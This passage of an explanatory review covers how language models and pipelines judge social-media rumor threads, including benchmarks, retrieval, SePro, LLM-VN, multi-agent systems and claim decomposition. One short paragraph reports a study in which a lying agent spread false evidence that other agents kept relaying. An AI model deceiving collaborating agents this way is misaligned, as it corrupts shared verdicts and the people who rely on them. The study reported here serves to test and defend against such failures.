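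To answer, a model has to find the proposal, collect its ten direct replies (but not the replies to those), and classify each one. Some users pledge money or quote the price of an electronic billboard, which is plainly support. Jokes about what the billboard should say also count as support. One reply asks whether Cupertino even has billboards, which counts as pushing back. Two replies give an opinion of the redesign but ignore the billboard, so they count as another topic even though the proposal is also about the redesign.

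The right answer is five, three and two. The wrong options are six, two and two; four, four and two; and three, five and two. A single misread reply can lead to a wrong option. If a model classifies each reply correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It can still pick the right option if its errors cancel or its count matches none of the four options.

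Counting the replies that support or deny a rumor is almost the same task, but a verdict seldom needs an exact count. Models do better on the questions about single comments and reply pairs, which are closer to what a verdict usually requires.

### Finding evidence and interpreting it

A model could get the billboard question wrong because it used the wrong replies or because it misread the right ones. To separate these causes, the researchers told the models which part of the discussion the question's author had marked as relevant. The average score rose from 43.9% to 55.0%, so failing to find the evidence explains a good share of the errors. When the models had to predict the relevant part themselves before answering, the average was only 44.9%.

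A further test of Claude Opus 4.7 used 510 questions from 30 discussions. In one condition, the model received the correct label for each comment under the question's rule. For the billboard question, these labels would mark each reply as endorsing, pushing back or moving on to something else.

| What Opus received besides the discussion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing more, told to think step by step | 63.1% |
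| The relevant region | 66.7% |
| Correct labels for each comment | 81.4% |
| The region and the labels | 98.6% |

When Opus was given both the labels and the region to look in, it had little left to do except combine the labels, and it almost never got that wrong. The labels alone added 18.3 points and the region alone added 3.6, which suggests that interpretation is the larger problem. Once Opus had the labels, the region added another 17.2 points, so knowing where to look helps a model much more when it correctly interprets what it finds there.

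The labels also reveal part of the answer because they already apply the question's rule, including debatable decisions such as whether a joke is an endorsement. Some of the 18.3 points may therefore come from learning the rule rather than from understanding the comments. A manual review of 50 errors that Opus made with the region supplied is consistent with this. In 60% of them, the model applied the question's rule too broadly, too narrowly or otherwise incorrectly. Another 16% involved the structure of the thread, 14% the counting rule, and 10% misleading surface features.

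When Opus had to list the relevant comments, label each one itself and then combine the labels, it scored 70.0%, 6.9 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### How much the models took from the discussion

The researchers also withheld or scrambled parts of the input to see whether models could answer without reading the thread properly. They ran these checks on samples of the questions, so small differences from the full test's scores mean little.

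| Input | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 31.5% |
| Title and first post, no replies | 35.4% |
| Question, no discussion | 38.0% |
| All comments in shuffled order | 40.4% |
| Full discussion in order | 43.9% |

*LongSocialBench* correctly presents these results as evidence that shortcuts aren't enough to solve the test. But reading the full discussion, typically 73,000 tokens, raised the average model's score only about six points above its score with the question alone. Stronger models probably gained more, since Opus scored 56.0% with the full discussion and a plain prompt, but the published averages combine stronger and weaker models.

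Shuffling the comments lowered the score by 3.5 points. If the shuffled comments still carried their reply links, a model could have rebuilt the reply tree, and the drop would understate how much structure helps.

Length explains little of the difficulty. The correlation between a discussion's length and the models' accuracy was −0.18, and accuracy fell by about 0.07 points for each additional 1,000 tokens, or about 3.5 points for each additional 50,000. But the shortest discussion has about 37,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how these models would do on a thread of twenty replies.

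### Retrieving comments or branches

A common remedy for long inputs is retrieval, in which a search program picks the passages that look relevant and the model reads only those. On these questions, every kind of retrieval scored lower on average than giving the model the full discussion.

| What the models read | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Full discussion | 43.9% |
| 20 comments chosen by search | 37.2% |
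| 50 comments chosen by search | 39.0% |
| 20 comments with short notes on what each passage adds | 42.3% |
| 50 comments with such notes | 42.7% |
| Comments or regions that the model chose itself | 42.1% |
| The largest branches, kept whole | 41.1% |

The models did no better with 20 retrieved comments than with the question alone. The search programs matched comments to the question by shared words or similar meaning, and both methods missed most of the evidence. On average, the top 20 comments contained 20% of the messages that the question's author had cited as evidence, and the top 50 contained 31%. The top 50 included all the evidence for only 3.5% of the questions.

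In the bridge thread, for example, a search for "Harbor Bridge closed" favors replies that repeat those words, such as copies of the rumor. It can miss the message about police at the east ramp and the reply "Wrong, look at the railings," which contain none of them. If the search finds the railings comment but not the message it answers, the comment looks like a denial of the closure. Search is least reliable for questions about a whole group of replies, because 20 good examples from a group of 40 don't show how the whole group divides.

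Search is harder in this test than it would be in ordinary use, because the search programs used the question as their query and the contributors avoided repeating distinctive phrases from the discussion in their questions. Someone checking a rumor would search for the claim itself, which shares more words with the thread. That search might find more of the evidence, or mostly people repeating the claim.

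Keeping branches whole recovered part of the loss. The intact reply links probably helped, because the method took the largest branches regardless of the question and so can't have succeeded by choosing relevant text. But a large branch may also contain far more text than 20 comments, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the extra text.

*Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026) describes a method for long documents with headings and subheadings that keeps the links without keeping whole branches. It selects passages by meaning and by shared words, then adds everything above each passage in the tree. In the bridge thread, selecting the railings comment would also bring in the photo comment and the first post, so the model's input would include what "wrong" refers to.

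In a reply thread, the messages below a reply also matter. If someone had answered the report about the police with "That's the ramp to the stadium, not the bridge," a method that adds only ancestors could select the report and leave out the correction. Documents rarely have this problem, since a subsection seldom contradicts its heading.

### Ways of writing the tree as text

A prompt can present the same reply tree as an indented outline, a list of reply links, or comments in the order they were posted. Several experiments have varied the format or order while keeping the links the same, mostly using abstract networks instead of conversations.

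In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 49 kinds of network puzzle, such as finding the shortest path between two points, and varied the numbering of the points, the order of the links and the format of the text. The links of the bridge thread, if sorted, would be 1–2, 1–3, 1–6, 2–5, 3–4, with all the replies to the first post together. If the list were shuffled, a model would have to scan every link to find those replies.

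Shuffling hurt most in two small models that other researchers had trained specially on such puzzles. Those models were also the most sensitive to format. Their scores typically varied by about ten points between formats, while the largest model, gpt-oss-120B, varied by about 3.5 points and scored 88% in three of the four formats. The small models were trained on one way of writing a network, and they apparently learned that format along with how to solve the puzzles.

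Link order also affected an older model. In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024), its accuracy on questions about whether points are connected was 89.4% when the description started at one point and worked outward level by level, and 78.4% when the links came in random order.

Showing the structure explicitly also helps, though the measured gains are small. *HiBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on tree puzzles, and the models did better with a drawn tree than with a list of links. On questions about academic papers, markers around each section raised accuracy by 1.1 points over plain text. These models date from early 2025 or before. For group conversations, *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models had particular trouble identifying who a message was addressed to when the prompt didn't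 make the structure explicit.

Compact formats are easy to damage. *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens* (2025), a study of ways to shorten prompts, notes that deleting any character from an indented tree can produce a different tree. In the version of the bridge thread that marks depth with dashes, "--Wrong, look at the railings" answers the photo comment. If one dash is missing, the same comment appears to answer the first post and reads as a denial.

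A more robust format would give every message a number and name the message it answers:

```
2 | user B | 09:06 | answers 1 | That photo is from 2019.
3 | user C | 09:08 | answers 1 | Is this confirmed?
4 | user D | 09:11 | answers 3 | Yes, police are turning cars back
                                 at the east ramp.
5 | user E | 09:15 | answers 2 | Wrong, look at the railings.
```

This keeps the author, the time and the links, but it uses more tokens, and the model has to look up each link. Models differ widely in how well they follow links through a long input. On a test that requires tracing connections step by step through more than 128,000 tokens, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4%, according to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*. Typical rumor threads are much shorter, so looking up a link should be easier.

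### Rumor threads are usually shallower

The discussions in *LongSocialBench* are mostly long arguments and expert answers. In rumor threads, by contrast, most replies answer the first post directly and receive no reply of their own, according to *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* (2025), so flattening these threads does little harm.

The remaining replies can still be important. *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer* (2026) gives examples of replies with strong stances deep in a chain. In the bridge thread, only two of the five replies are nested, but one of them is the report from the east ramp.

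Shallow threads aren't necessarily easy for models. The Stack Exchange discussions have an average maximum depth of two levels, compared with about 13 for Hacker News, yet the models averaged 43.6% on Stack Exchange and 44.9% on Hacker News. The comparison is rough because the questions differ between the sites, but it fits the finding that much of the difficulty lies in interpreting comments rather than tracing links.

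None of the test's questions are about whether a claim is true. A model could miscount the replies about a billboard but still recognize a decisive rebuttal, or it could describe a thread perfectly and accept a lie in it. The test also includes no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, and several of that model's strongest competitors in the test, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. To measure how reply structure affects verdicts, researchers would need to give current models the same rumor threads with and without the reply links and compare their veracity labels.

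## Dividing, selecting and restructuring the thread

Before a thread reaches a language model, a program can split it into batches, keep only some of the comments or rearrange them. The program can also combine several answers into one verdict. Researchers call this orchestration. It can remove most of the jokes and reposts from a Harbor Bridge thread with hundreds of comments, but it can also remove the report from the east ramp.

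### Batches of 100 comments

LeRuD, the system Liu and colleagues built on GPT-3.5, sorts a thread's comments by posting time because comments from the same period tend to share an attitude. It gives the model 100 comments at a time, and each prompt repeats the claim and the instructions. All the batches go into the same session, so the model can refer to its earlier answers. Its answer after the last batch is the verdict. The average Weibo thread has 816 comments and takes nine batches.

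Without the batches, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.8% on Twitter and from 98.1% to 93.3% on Weibo, where the model made about three and a half times as many errors. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger loss on Weibo to its longer threads, and conclude that the model has trouble reasoning over too much information.

But the batches share a session, so when the model gives its last answer, it still has all 816 comments and its eight earlier answers available, unless the session has outgrown the context window and lost its oldest text. The gain may therefore come from something other than a shorter input. The batches covered every comment, including the parts of the longest threads that the single prompt left out. Batching also makes the model write down what it has found so far, and a note that several users doubt the trucks could carry the load may be easier to use later than the comments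 themselves. Finally, the last batch contains the newest comments, which Weibo users may have written long after a debunking.

Running each batch of comments in a fresh session and taking a vote over the answers would show whether shorter input helps by itself. Shuffling the comments before dividing them would show how much the result depends on the newest ones coming last. The published ablation, which removes one component at a time, includes neither test.

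Taking the last answer is also risky when a thread drifts off topic. If someone settles the bridge question in the second batch and the ninth consists of jokes, the verdict depends on whether the model still gives weight to the earlier evidence. A vote over the batches would reduce that risk, but it would give early batches with no evidence as much influence as later ones.

### SePro's selection

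Zeng and colleagues designed SePro to give the language model a short selection from the thread instead. It works in five steps:

1. A program links the messages in two graphs. One contains the reply and repost links. The other links messages with similar wording: the program averages number codes for the words in each message and links two messages if the cosine similarity of their averages exceeds 0.8.
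2. A graph attention network, a graph neural network that learns how much weight each message should give to each of its neighbors, learns from labeled threads to predict a thread's label from the two graphs.
3. The program scores every message by the weight it receives and keeps the 50 with the highest scores. Zeng and colleagues call these the global comments.
4. If a reply stays in but the message it answers doesn't, the program attaches the reply to the next message up. It then writes the result as an outline, with dashes for depth.
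5. Separately, the program picks 50 direct replies to the claim, the local comments. It drops very short ones (under five words in English or five characters in Chinese) and ranks the rest by information entropy.

The language model receives the claim, both selections and the graph network's predicted probabilities. The prompt lists what the model should consider before it chooses a label: writing style, consistency, the two sets of comments, the spreading pattern and the graph network's prediction.

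The score in step 3 is an average of two shares. Let α(*u*, *i*) be the weight that message *u* gives to message *i* in one of the graphs. Then

share(*i*) = Σ*ᵤ* α(*u*, *i*) / Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ᵤ* α(*u*, *j*)

score(*i*) = ½ × [share(*i*) in the reply graph + share(*i*) in the similarity graph]

The first formula divides the weight that message *i* receives by the weight that all messages receive. (The denominator in the printed version for the reply graph sums over the similarity graph's links, which looks like a misprint.) Suppose that a comment in a thread of 800 messages receives 2% of the weight in the reply graph and 1% in the similarity graph. Its score is 1.5%, twelve times the average score of 0.125%, so it has a good chance of being kept.

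A comment can score high without containing evidence. The network learns its weights by predicting labels, and the training data don't mark which comments were informative. Comments that drew many replies or resemble many others can also collect more weight because they have more neighbors, so an eyewitness report with no replies and unusual wording may get less.

The entropy ranking in step 5 has a similar weakness. The entropy of a comment is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of its *i*-th word. If these probabilities are word frequencies within the comment, a comment of *n* different words scores log *n*, so the ranking mostly favors longer comments. In the bridge thread, the length filter would drop "Is this confirmed?", the question that prompted the witness's answer. That answer isn't a direct reply to the claim, so it could be kept only as a global comment.

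Reattaching replies can change their meaning. If the program drops "Is this confirmed?" and keeps the report about the police, the report is reattached to the first post and still makes sense. But if it drops the photo comment and keeps "Wrong, look at the railings", the reply again looks like a denial. Keeping the parent of every selected reply would prevent this but make the prompt somewhat longer.

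An example from Zeng and colleagues shows how uneven the selection can be. A Weibo post promised that if China won the most gold medals at the London Olympics, someone who reposted it would get an iPhone 4S. One commenter wrote that this should count as fraud. Neither of the printed selections includes that comment, but both include many that do little more than tag other users. The local comments included some doubts, and GPT-3.5 correctly labeled the post a false rumor.

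### Selection without training

SePro needs labeled threads to train its graph network, but a variant called SePro-U does not. SePro-U combines the two graphs into one, weighting reply links at 0.3 and similarity links at 0.7. It then divides the messages into 50 clusters by spectral clustering, which groups items with many links among them, and keeps the messages with the most links from each cluster. The local comments are the same as in SePro, but the prompt contains no prediction from a trained model.

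Clustering can reduce repetition, because a hundred near-identical comments may fall into one cluster, from which only a few are kept. A lone report could also be kept if it forms its own small cluster. Within a larger cluster, though, the best-connected comment is the most typical one and may not be the most informative.

The table shows percent accuracy on the newest 10% of claims.

| System | Twitter, four labels | Weibo, two labels |
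|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with ReAct | 76.5 | 86.6 |
| LeRuD | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| SePro-U | 80.3 | 89.4 |
| Graph attention network, no language model | 88.0 | 92.4 |
| SePro | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| SBAG, no language model | 94.2 | 95.7 |

SePro-U was the best method that used no labeled examples, but its lead is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports a 5.55-point lead over ReAct on Weibo, but the scores in the table differ by 2.8 points. On Twitter, its closest competitor was LeRuD, 2.3 points behind. The test included about 231 Twitter claims and 417 Weibo claims, so these leads amount to roughly five claims on Twitter and twelve on Weibo.

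### How much SePro borrows from its graph network

SePro beat SePro-U by 11.3 points on Twitter and 5.7 on Weibo. Better selection may explain some of the difference, but SePro also gave GPT-3.5 the graph network's prediction. For the iPhone post, the network gave "false rumor" a probability of 67%, and GPT-3.5 listed this among the clues it had used. GPT-3.5 also listed the network's prediction in the other printed example, a motivational post that the network rated 78% likely to be a non-rumor.

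Zeng and colleagues ran ablations that removed the local comments, the global module or the list of clues, but they did not test removing only the prediction. The graph attention network in the table is a separate system used for comparison, so its score doesn't show how well the network inside SePro performs without GPT-3.5.

A later rerun suggests that the language model added little on Weibo. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* tested SePro on Weibo and on PHEME, where the task was to separate rumors from non-rumors. On Weibo, a graph attention network alone scored 94.7%, SePro scored 95.0%, and a weighted average of the network's and a language model's probabilities scored 95.1%. On PHEME, SePro scored 83.1%, somewhat better than the network alone (81.1%) and the average (82.3%).

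Zeng and colleagues argue that SePro is worth using despite being slightly less accurate than the best graph models, because it explains its verdicts. Ten student volunteers rated the soundness of its explanations at 3.9 out of 5 for Twitter and 4.1 for Weibo, compared with 3.5 and 3.6 for plain GPT-3.5. But an editor cannot use the thread to check an explanation that cites a trained model's probability.

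### The language model as a scorer

The same 2026 paper describes LLM-VN, which leaves the verdict to a graph model and uses a language model only to score parts of the thread. The language model reads the original post, lists its factual claims, compares them with knowledge from its training, and gives a starting probability that the post is a rumor. It then reads the path from the post to each reply and revises that probability. The bridge thread has five replies, so it has five paths: 1-2, 1-3, 1-6, 1-2-5 and 1-3-4. The model's instructions are to give concrete evidence more weight than tone or bare agreement.

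The system then adds a node representing "is a rumor" to the reply tree. It links this node to every reply whose path scores above a threshold. If fewer than a fifth of the replies qualify, it links the node to the top-scoring fifth instead. A graph model uses the enlarged tree to predict whether the original post should also be linked to the node. If the model predicts a link, the system labels the post a rumor.

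Paths on Weibo average 2.7 messages including the original post, though the longest has 73 messages and 8,385 tokens. The language model's input also shows which message each reply answers. The model never receives the doubt about the photo and the report about the police together, so the graph model has to combine what the two paths imply, using only the scores and numerical encodings of the text.

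The researchers added these path scores to seven graph models, using DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. The table shows percent accuracy for five of them. "Averaged" means a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, without the extra node.

| Graph model | PHEME: alone | PHEME: averaged | PHEME: path scores | Weibo: alone | Weibo: averaged | Weibo: path scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
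| Bi-GCN | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 98.8 |
| Graph attention network | 81.1 | 82.3 | 84.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 98.2 |
| DDGCN | 85.5 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| HD-TRANs | 76.6 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| RvNN | 76.3 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 78.0 |

Path scores improved all seven models, by 1.8 to 5.0 points on PHEME and 0.9 to 3.5 on Weibo, and they did better than averaging wherever the researchers tried both. With Qwen-Plus as the language model instead of DeepSeek-V3, the gains on PHEME ranged from 0.9 to 2.3 points, and each graph model gained at most half as much as it had with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers nevertheless write that the two sets of results closely mirror each other.

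Leaving the verdict to a trained model has a clear advantage because the two language models made opposite mistakes. With a basic prompt, DeepSeek-V3 recognized only 16 to 42% of the rumors in each PHEME event, but 78 to 92% of the non-rumors. Qwen-Plus recognized 87 to 94% of the rumors, but only 19 to 35% of the non-rumors. Choosing a threshold on labeled threads can partly correct this kind of bias, but someone using a model zero-shot may not know the bias exists.

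Some of DeepSeek-V3's errors may come from the word "rumor". In one example, a language model was given a tweet saying that 10 people had died in the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting, and answered that the tweet wasn't a rumor because the attack really happened. The researchers note that the model overlooked the final death toll of 12. But PHEME labels a tweet a rumor if its claim was unconfirmed at the time, so a tweet with the correct death toll could also have been a rumor. LLM-VN has a similar problem, since its prompts mainly have the model check whether the post conflicts with known facts.

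The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new event. The language model draws on background knowledge about events from 2014 and 2015, and the researchers mixed tweets from all five PHEME events across the training and test sets. They state that they used the usual benchmark setup rather than a strict test of early detection.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the path scores. With a two-directional graph attention network, average accuracy over the five events rose from 80.1% to 87.6%. (Another table gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same full system.) Accuracy was already 85.6% when the researchers predicted the label from the original post's position in the graph alone, without the extra node. According to their description, no information flows out of the extra node, so the path scores shouldn't have affected that prediction. If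 that description is complete, most of the improvement came from other differences between the graph models.

### Deep branches first

In *Large Language Models for Misinformation Detection Based on Multi-angle Analysis*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) reorder the comments. They put the deepest branches directly after the original post and the shallow ones at the end, because they expect long exchanges to contain the most meaning. In the bridge thread, "Stay safe, everyone" would come last. A language model then answers ten questions about the thread, on subjects such as inflammatory language, factual consistency and users' reactions.

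A second model turns the thread and the ten answers into lists of numbers, and a small trained classifier predicts the label from both. It reached an F1 of 0.928 on Weibo, 0.954 on Twitter15 and 0.958 on Twitter16. The Twitter collections were limited to true and false rumors. Without the answers, F1 fell to 0.865 on Weibo but only to 0.956 on Twitter16, where the thread text alone did almost as well. The ablation doesn't vary the order of the comments, so it can't show whether putting deep branches first helps. The five-fold cross-validation may have put near-copies of the same rumor in both the training and test sets, which would raise the scores.

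### A filter for 15 million posts

One working system for election rumors avoids thread analysis altogether. In *Beyond the "Truth"*, Casanova and Alvarez (2026) collected nearly 15 million posts and reposts from Truth Social and searched them for election rumors listed by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They considered methods that read reply trees, split claims into parts or run a language model over long threads, but rejected them for their purpose because conversations on Truth Social rarely form deep trees with mixed opinions, and because the extra steps would add "dramatic cost for little gain" on every post.

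Their system first runs two lightweight filters in parallel. One is RoBERTa, a small language model trained on a mixture of real posts and examples written by GPT-4o mini. The other is a list of several hundred keywords. About 6.8% of posts, or roughly a million, get through to GPT-4o mini, which decides whether each post matches one of the listed rumors. The system then prompts it again to ask whether it is certain.

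To test the system, one trained annotator checked 250 posts that the system had labeled as rumors and 250 that it hadn't. The system was right on 94.6% of the 500. All 27 errors were posts wrongly labeled as rumors, mostly vague statements that elections are vulnerable. Casanova and Alvarez report perfect recall because the annotator found no rumors among the 250 posts that the system hadn't labeled as rumors.

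That sample is too small to support the claim. If a random sample of 250 contains no rumors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (roughly 3/250, at 95% confidence). At that rate, the roughly 14.8 million unlabeled posts would include about 177,000 missed rumors, more than the 99,000 posts that the system labeled. The real number may be far lower, but the test can't establish that. Errors in the first stage also matter most, because GPT-4o mini doesn't receive the posts that the first stage misses and so can't recover them.

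The language model only has to match posts to claims that CISA had already judged, much as in the PolitiFact experiment, so the system doesn't verify new rumors.

### When to ask the model

The number of calls also depends on when a system asks for a verdict. Someone following the bridge thread live could ask the language model again after every reply, but that would be expensive, and the answer might keep changing. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (Zeng, Shao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from SePro's) describes a small program trained to decide when to ask. The program reads each new post and either waits or stops. When it stops, the language model reads the posts so far and gives its only answer.

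For training, the researchers take a few labeled threads and record the language model's answer after each post. Suppose the answers for a thread about a rumor are "non-rumor", "rumor", "non-rumor", "rumor", "rumor". One example for the program to imitate stops after the second post, where the answer is first correct. A more cautious example stops after the fourth, because the answer is correct from then on. The program also learns to avoid the patterns in threads where the language model settles on a wrong answer.

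At 20 tokens per post, asking the model after each of 200 posts would send it about 402,000 tokens in total, while asking once after 60 posts would send 1,200. The researchers report that the method made detection faster and more accurate on four datasets, with Mistral, Llama 3 and ChatGPT as the language model. However, the language model can answer only "rumor" or "non-rumor", so although the program can wait for more evidence, the system can't give "unverified" as its final verdict.

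### Systems with several agents

Newer fact-checking systems often divide the work among several language-model agents. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists the agents' typical roles as analyzing the claim, retrieving evidence, giving the verdict and explaining it. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), the verdict agent compares the claim with one passage at a time and records whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient, along with a confidence score. It then combines these judgments, giving less weight to poor passages, and may abstain if the evidence is thin or mixed.

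*TRUST Agents* works on retrieved passages, not replies, but the same procedure could process a thread comment by comment. It would then need to recognize copied comments, because its confidence rises when several good passages agree.

Casanova and Alvarez describe another design, which sorts comments into supporting and opposing groups and has agents debate the two sides. They note that it needs real disagreement in the comments, which is scarce on a platform whose users mostly share one political outlook.

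Communication between agents can also spread a falsehood. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gave agents separate pieces of evidence and had them work out a fact together. Groups of honest agents could do this, but groups were substantially less successful when one agent lied about a key piece. The others sometimes kept passing on the false evidence after the liar left. Adding observers without evidence of their own made groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but left them uncertain instead of leading them to the right one. Uncertainty may be the better outcome when a rumor is unsettled.

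A similar failure could occur if each agent summarized one branch of a rumor thread. A fabricated eyewitness report would reach the other agents in a summary, possibly without the username, time or position in the thread that might have raised doubts. *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends that systems track which evidence is first-hand and which is repetition.

### What the steps cost

The table gives a rough count for one thread of 816 comments, at 20 tokens per comment. It excludes the model's answers and assumes that every call in a session resends the earlier comments.

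| Method | Calls to the language model | Tokens of thread text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole thread in one prompt | 1 | 16,000 |
| LeRuD | 9 | 88,000 |
| SePro | 1 | 2,000 |
| LLM-VN | 817 | 44,000 |

Zeng and colleagues report measured token use only in a chart, which broadly agrees with this count. LeRuD's token use rose steeply with thread size, while SePro's stayed low. But SePro's graph network has to be trained on labeled threads, which took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor.

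The count understates LLM-VN's cost because every call also includes long instructions and background information on the post. But the calls are independent, so they can run at the same time. Running 100 at once, the researchers scored 96,344 PHEME posts in 40 to 50 minutes for $5 to $10. The 3.8 million Weibo posts took 35 to 40 hours and cost $80 to $100, or about two to three cents per thread. On PHEME, scoring only 60% of the paths preserved about two-thirds of the accuracy gain.

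### Stronger models

These methods date from a time when models handled long prompts poorly, so a better model might not need them. When Zeng and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o in SePro, accuracy on Weibo rose from 95.1% to 96.7%, or about seven more claims classified correctly. SePro improved on a plain prompt with all four models tested, but it helped GPT-3.5 the most. This fits the idea that stronger models need less preparation of the thread, although SePro also did poorly with the two Llama 3 models. GPT-4o also received the graph network's prediction, so its score doesn't show how well it would do with the selected comments alone.

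Newer models still perform far worse than humans on whole discussions, according to *LongSocialBench*, which tested 18 models in 29 settings. The test didn't include questions about rumors, so it doesn't show whether dividing or selecting the comments would improve a current model's verdicts.

Even when a model can handle a whole thread, cost is a reason to filter. A newsroom checking one doubtful post can give a current model the entire thread, but a platform with millions of posts a day has to choose which ones a large model should read.

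## Splitting a claim into parts and combining the verdicts

A program can also split the claim instead of the thread. Suppose a longer version of the bridge rumor appears on the morning of May 12: "A cable on the Harbor Bridge snapped at 8:40 this morning and hit two cars, police have closed it in both directions, and engineers warn that a second cable could fail."

An editor can't tell from a single verdict of "false" or "unverified" on a whole post which part is the problem. In decompose-then-verify, a language model splits the claim into sub-claims, a verifier (the model that judges a statement against evidence) checks each one, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. The method comes partly from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure how much of a model-written biography is accurate.

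### One claim, step by step

The splitter first produces something like this:

```
1  A cable on the Harbor Bridge snapped at 8:40 this morning.
2  It hit two cars.
3  Police have closed it in both directions.
4  Engineers warn that a second cable could fail.
```

The search program and the verifier will handle each line separately, so each has to make sense alone. "It" means the cable in line 2 and the bridge in line 3, and "this morning" needs a date. The splitter, or a second call to the model, rewrites the lines:

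```
1  A cable on the Harbor Bridge snapped at 8:40 a.m. on May 12.
2  The cable that snapped on the Harbor Bridge on May 12 hit two cars.
3  Police closed the Harbor Bridge in both directions on May 12.
4  Engineers warned on May 12 that a second cable on the Harbor
   Bridge could fail.
```

A program then searches for evidence on each line. Say it finds a local radio report with photos for lines 1 and 2, a police traffic notice for line 3, and only copies of the post for line 4. The verifier labels the first three lines "supported" and the last one "not supported". Under the usual rule, a claim is supported only if every part is, so the whole claim is "not supported".

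Most of these systems have only two labels, so "not supported" covers both parts that the evidence contradicts and parts that nobody has confirmed, a difference that matters for rumors. A three-label version of the rule would label the claim false if the evidence contradicts any part, true if it supports every part, and unverified otherwise. The bridge claim would then be unverified, and the editor would know to call the engineers.

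FActScore reports the share of facts that the evidence supports, rather than a single verdict. Its biographies have 110 to 150 words and contain 26 to 41 facts each, according to *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of cheaper verifiers. With five documents per fact, one biography takes 130 to 205 checks. A biography with 38 correct facts out of 40 scores 95%, which is a fair description, although the all-parts rule would reject it. For a rumor, the share can be badly misleading, because three true, harmless details and one false accusation would score 75%.

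### The arithmetic of the all-parts rule

Suppose a verifier judges any single part correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It accepts a true claim with four parts only if it gets all four right:

0.9⁴ = 0.66

It accepts a claim with one false part only if it wrongly accepts that part and rightly accepts the other three:

0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.07

So it passes 66% of true claims and rejects 93% of those with one false part. About 3 points of that 93% come from claims where it misses the false part but mistakenly rejects a true one. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 79%. Most studies of splitting report this measure, and guessing scores 50% on it.

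A verifier that reads the whole claim at once and is right 80% of the time does slightly better, with one call instead of four. To draw level, the verifier of the parts would need to be right about 90.5% of the time. More parts make it harder:

| Parts | True claims accepted | Claims with one false part caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 91% | 86% |
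| 4 | 66% | 93% | 79% |
| 8 | 43% | 95% | 69% |
| 30 | 4% | 99.5% | 52% |

The 66% figure assumes that the verifier's errors are independent, but if the radio report gives the wrong date, the verifier may reject lines 1 and 2 together. A second error on the same claim does no further harm, because one is enough to reject it. A verifier that is right on 90% of parts could therefore accept anywhere from 60% of true four-part claims, if no two errors ever fall on the same claim, to 90%, if errors always hit all four parts at once. The 66% is near the bottom of that range. The truth of one part can also depend on another. If no cable snapped, then no cable hit two cars, so the verifier has two chances to catch the falsehood.

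The result also depends on whether the verifier makes more mistakes on true parts or on false ones. A verifier that is right on 95% of true parts and 85% of false parts accepts 81% of true claims and rejects 87% of claims with one false part. Its balanced accuracy is 84%, which is higher than the direct verifier's. This calculation ignores mistakes by the splitter, and if the splitter drops the false part, no verifier can catch it.

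Some systems use a softer rule, in which the verifier scores each part from 0 to 1 and the claim passes if the harmonic mean of the scores exceeds 0.5. With scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 4/(3/0.9 + 1/0.1), or 0.30, and the claim fails. But a text with eleven or more parts passes even if one part scores 0.1, as long as the others score 0.9. That may be acceptable for a long chatbot answer, but it is an odd way to judge a rumor.

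In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared averaging the scores with taking the lowest one, which is the closest equivalent of the all-parts rule. The lowest score's correlation with the accuracy of model-written answers was 0.10 to 0.17 lower on average. However, they defined accuracy as the share of an answer's parts that were correct, which an average naturally fits better. They note that the lowest score may still be preferable where any unsupported statement is serious.

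### Errors in the splitting

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases where a verifier judged the whole text correctly but failed after the text was split, and classified the splitting errors that caused these failures.

Splitting a claim can lose a qualifier or the link between two facts. One claim in their collection says that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because of remarks by Imran Khan. The split kept the cancellations and deportations but dropped the reason. If the numbers are right but the reason is invented, every part will be verified and the false claim will be accepted. A split can also leave a time in only one of the parts that need it. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give the example of a website that went offline because its database crashed at 09:18. After the split, only the part about the database includes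 the time, so a search about the website could turn up a different outage.

Splitting a claim can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" can't be verified without the earlier sentence about Einstein. Automatic checks can miss this. The check that Tran and colleagues use counts a name as preserved if it appears in any sub-claim, so this split gets a perfect score, and a separate check has to flag the pronoun.

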